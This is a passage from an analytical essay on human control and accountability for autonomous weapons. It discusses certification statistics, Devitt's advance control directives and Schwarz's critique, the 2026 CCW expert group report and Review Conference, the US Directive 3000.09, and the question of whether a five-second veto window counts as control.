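Certifying the weapon is also difficult because it takes many trials to show that mistakes are rare. If a tester sees no mistakes in n independent trials, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a weapon makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those of the next war. Cummings concedes that engineers cannot yet predict when image-recognition software will fail. It may recognise a school bus on the road but not one lying on its side, and vehicles on battlefields are often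 in odd positions. Showing that a weapon is better than people would also require statistics on human targeting errors, and Bo complains that nobody has good ones.

Certifiers are also remote from the harm. They may work years before a strike and never learn whom the weapon killed. Their careers or their company's sales may also depend on the weapon passing. But distance does not excuse them, because a certifier who has read a weapon's test reports may know far more about its errors than the operator does.

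Cummings proposes holding certifiers accountable by ending American weapons manufacturers' current indemnity against battlefield accidents. This would give manufacturers a reason to test properly, but also to certify a weapon only for conditions so narrow that no real battle meets them. The commander who used it outside those conditions would then be blamed. A better certificate would be based on the conditions in which the armed force expects to fight, and would lapse after an unexplained wrongful strike.

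### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adapts a medical method for recording such decisions. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would decide in advance what a weapon may do when people cannot intervene. Devitt has in mind systems that react too fast for anyone to follow, swarms with too many members to watch, and slow systems, such as an underwater drone that crosses an ocean at a few knots while its supervisors lose interest.

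The commander would prepare by running simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that he could follow each decision. The directive would then set out the system's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it suits, the missions he authorises, his legal obligations and the risks he accepts. It would also distinguish the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from those the commander is responsible for, and specify what records the system must keep. Planning also has to cover inaction. For example, an uncrewed naval vessel might come across people on a stranded ship, and someone has to decide beforehand whether it should reveal its position to help them.

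A directive could address the hospital case by permitting attacks only on radars at positions that planners had checked. The weapon would then ignore a radar that had moved to the hospital, but it would still attack one that stayed in place after the army set up a field hospital beside it.

Devitt admits there is ample evidence that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take unexpected turns and patients and doctors cannot discuss every possibility. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. The first reply is good, and it favours short, simple missions. The second is weaker, because the danger is that a weapon will keep following its instructions after the situation has changed.

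The comparison with medicine also fails because a patient's directive has authority when she is deciding about her own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns other people, who have not consented. More planning cannot change this. A commander can use a directive to record his reasons and show that he thought about the risks, but the attack has to be justified on other grounds.

A signature can also create a scapegoat. A commander may receive a 200-page directive the night before an operation, without the test results, and sign because refusing would end his career. If the weapon then kills civilians, everyone else can blame him because he signed. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for sane, well-meaning soldiers who become moral crumple zones because their diminished role in a complex system takes away their freedom to decide, their grasp of the situation and their ability to act.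 She also points out that misleading or insufficient information can invalidate a patient's consent, and argues that a commander who was given only some of the relevant facts is not morally responsible for what he authorised.

Devitt's conditions protect the commander only if an inquiry can check them. The directive should therefore list the test reports he received, the time he had to read them, any objections he raised and the names of anyone who overruled him. Devitt considers making a whole team responsible, and mentions a proposed Australian law under which the company behind a self-driving car's software would be liable for the software's errors. She prefers to hold particular people responsible for acts of war, because these are political acts for which other states will demand an answer. Naming one commander need not excuse an engineer who concealed a fault from him, since the tracing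 condition requires at least one responsible person and allows for several.

### Whether planners can still judge for themselves

*Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, questions an assumption behind all these proposals, that someone is still capable of the moral judgement that control requires. Schwarz rejects the view that weapons are neutral tools until someone uses them. Operators of AI weapons work among sensors, software and screens that shape what they notice and what options they consider. Schwarz, who also draws on Fischer and Ravizza, holds that moral agents have to see themselves as such, know enough to foresee the likely results and decide by a process that is their own. She argues that working with fast and opaque systems erodes these capacities, because it encourages quick,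 automatic thinking and leads people to treat the machine as the expert on what is right.

Planning before launch gives commanders more time, but it doesn't make the software easier to understand. Schwarz describes image-recognition software that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its pictures usually stood on snow. A commander could run many simulated missions without discovering that a weapon recognises missile launchers by something equally irrelevant. Commanders may also depend on software for the planning itself. Devitt expects AI to model the results of different options for them, and a commander who accepts those results without question has no more control than a reviewer who approves every name.

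Much of Schwarz's evidence comes from research on automation bias, and the later experiments with officers in Brussels and cadets at West Point had more mixed results. But they did not cover years of work with such systems, so Schwarz may still be right about long-term effects. If she is, operators whose judgement has weakened may deserve less blame, and more of it belongs to the people who chose the system and assigned them to it. An army could reduce the danger by having officers who do not use a weapon every day review the plans for it.

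Schwarz also points out that people can show mercy to someone the rules allow them to kill. Devitt's earlier paper retells a story from Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan realised that a little girl herding goats was circling them and reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Nobody on the team targeted her, but a weapon programmed to attack lawful targets might have. Planners could add a rule about children, but they could not list everyone a soldier on the spot would decide to spare. The same objection applies to artillery, since an officer cannot show mercy to people he does not see, but it is still a good reason to limit unsupervised weapons to incoming missiles and unoccupied equipment.

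## International rules on human control up to November 2026

No treaty requires an army to limit its autonomous weapons in this way. Governments have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing an "instrument", but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

### A convention that one state can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols set its rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want another protocol for autonomous weapons.

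The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They have not agreed new limits on a weapon since the mid-1990s, although they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions gave up on the Convention and wrote their own treaty in 2008, which the United States and Russia have not joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons written outside the Convention could be stricter too, but the states with the most of these weapons would probably not join.

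Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, has done most of the work.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It later said that such control required predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the possibility of timely intervention, and accountability. The requirements for information and timely intervention closely match the knowledge and control conditions of responsibility.

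States never agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control". The United States argued in 2018 that the aim should be for weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which more automation can sometimes help them do. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which says that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that weapons comply with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at any stage of a weapon's life. How much interaction is needed depends on the weapon and the circumstances. An army could satisfy the principle with a well-designed console, or with careful planning and no console.

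From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether "context-appropriate" meant that people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. By December 2025, the draft no longer prohibited weapons for lacking such control. It described control as "needed" for lawful use and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it.

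In the last week of talks, the phrase "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of the controls an army may need. Under the new wording, a limit built into the software can count as control, provided that a human exercised judgement in setting it.

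### The expert group's report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table compares the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with what the chair and others have said about the later versions. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | The adopted report requires "control and human judgment" |
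| Understanding | States should ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood" | The adopted report requires that its use and effects "can be understood" |
| Interfaces | States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" | No reported deletion |
| Training | Staff should learn the "capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions" | No reported deletion |
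| Automation bias | States should "prevent and mitigate" it "as much as possible" | Still in the draft of 3 September |
| Accountability | It "cannot be transferred to machines" | Still in the draft of 3 September |

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that he had replaced "understood" with "can be understood" because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something. The change weakens the text. In 2003, the Army's test reports on Patriot might have satisfied the adopted wording, even though nobody had told the crews what was in them.

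According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final text lost references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. It campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

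Before the report was adopted, the chair put on record that the group's description covers any weapon capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its makers intended it for. This makes that part of the report stricter than it might have been. A Patriot battery, for example, would count even while its crew keep it in semi-automatic mode. The description still excludes software like Lavender, which only proposes targets.

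Governments disagree about what they accepted. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye said that the wording on control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Bangladesh had warned that indirect control must not become merely remote or procedural, and that words such as "can" and "include" could make safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the listed measures as obligations that a state must meet all together.

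### The conference that would not say "negotiate"

The parties hold a Review Conference every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other accounts say the verb was "elaborate". Under the mandate, the expert group will work on an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement"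 that kept a binding treaty possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

Russia led the opposition. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays a Guardian account in which diplomats involved said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the reasons Russia had given the conference's preparatory committee in September. Russia considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable and sees no convincing case for more restrictions. It also expects the weapons to bring humanitarian benefits. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

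The United States also holds that existing law is enough and declined to commit to a binding treaty. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as other opponents of a binding law, but describes European and NATO states in general as open to a new protocol.

Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. But if each state decides for itself what human control requires, one army may treat a five-second veto as control while its neighbour does not. Austria gave this as a reason for a treaty, warning that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. It also argued that another round of discussion would not settle what the experts had left open. Panama thinks human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime.

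The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted negotiations to begin in 2027. In a working paper published before the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the others to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A house is a lawful target only while soldiers use it, and they may leave before the weapon arrives, whereas a tank is much less likely to have become a civilian object by then. After the conference, the ICRC expressed regret at a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons as well.

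It also urged governments to respond to a call from 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Those states voted for it in October in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, as the Turkish outlet Anews also reports. The Assembly's plenary votes separately and normally takes up the committee's drafts in December. An "instrument" can be a political declaration, so the 163 states do not necessarily want a binding treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the conference.

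### The American standard

The United States has had its own rule since 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

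The directive is more specific about equipment than the Geneva draft. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and it requires realistic tests of the weapon. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. Commanders and operators must be trained to understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

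Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, they do not have to review certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Operators of these weapons tend to have the least time to intervene. The interface and training requirements still apply, but without the senior review there is one less check on whether the operator's veto is usable. The directive is only policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without the consent of Congress or other countries.

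### A veto of five seconds

The expert group's description of an autonomous weapon would cover a battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its operator stops it within five seconds, because the battery can attack by itself.

Under the December draft, states should have a human assess the legal obligations, limit the types of target, and restrict the duration, area and number of attacks. A commander can do all this before switching the battery to automatic. The draft also asks that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a battery whose missiles destroy themselves after a miss might meet that measure without any veto. A battery with a five-second veto window would therefore probably satisfy the draft, but only because the draft does not require a veto.

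Singapore used a similar case to oppose a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. It argued that a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a threat arrives within seconds. This is a good reason not to require a veto in every case, but a state that relies on it in Geneva cannot fairly blame an operator before a board of inquiry for failing to use a veto within seconds.

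The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about the veto but applies a harder test. It told the experts that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, though the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The battery could pass this test in a desert with no air traffic, even if the operator never looked at her screen. With a veto of the same length, it could fail under a busy airline route, because the commander cannot rule out that it will mistake an airliner for a missile and the operator has no time to find out.

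The American directive might seem stricter because it expects the operator of a supervised weapon to be able to stop an engagement in time, and five seconds may be too short for a useful check. The Pentagon could reply that the commander exercised appropriate judgement when he chose automatic mode. Whether he did depends on what he knew about the battery's errors, and the word "appropriate" does not specify how much he had to know.

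Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 also fall largely outside a test based on humanitarian law, which exists mainly to protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and does not generally forbid an army to hit its own aircraft by mistake. The draft's clause on interfaces is broader, since one of its stated purposes is to reduce "unintended engagements", but it says only that states "should" provide such interfaces.

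### Unmeasured requirements and uncertain penalties

None of these texts sets a measurable requirement for an interface, such as a minimum time for a veto, a maximum number of weapons per operator or a proportion of errors that a crew must catch. The ICRC, which wants the listed measures to be compulsory, pointed out that they set no thresholds even for the area or duration of an operation.

A single minimum time for a veto would be arbitrary, because five seconds may be enough to stop a launch at a clearly marked airliner, while five minutes may be too little to identify a man in a crowd. Armies would also soon treat the minimum as sufficient. But a rule could require each state to set and test a minimum for each weapon. An army might show its crews 100 staged errors under combat conditions and record how many they stop before the time for a veto runs out. If they stopped 20, the army could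 no longer claim that the veto was an effective safeguard. States might keep the result secret, but an inquiry could ask for it after a wrongful death.

The expert group's report creates no legal duties, so nobody can yet be punished for breaching it. If a later protocol required understandable interfaces, a state that supplied a bad one would be responsible to the other parties. However, the Convention has no court to hear their complaint. The December draft left investigations to states' own "internal mechanisms", which would mean an army judging a console it had bought and approved.

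The draft also required states to ensure "individual accountability" for the use of these weapons, but did not specify who should be accountable. If an officer accepted an unreadable display, that alone would not be a war crime, and a court would usually need proof of intent to convict him for the deaths that followed. Breaches of the American directive are handled through military discipline. The operator is the easiest person to discipline, because her orders and training records show what she was supposed to do. To hold the officer who accepted the console responsible in the same way, an army would have to record who he was, which tests he had read, and how much time he considered sufficient for an operator to veto an attack.
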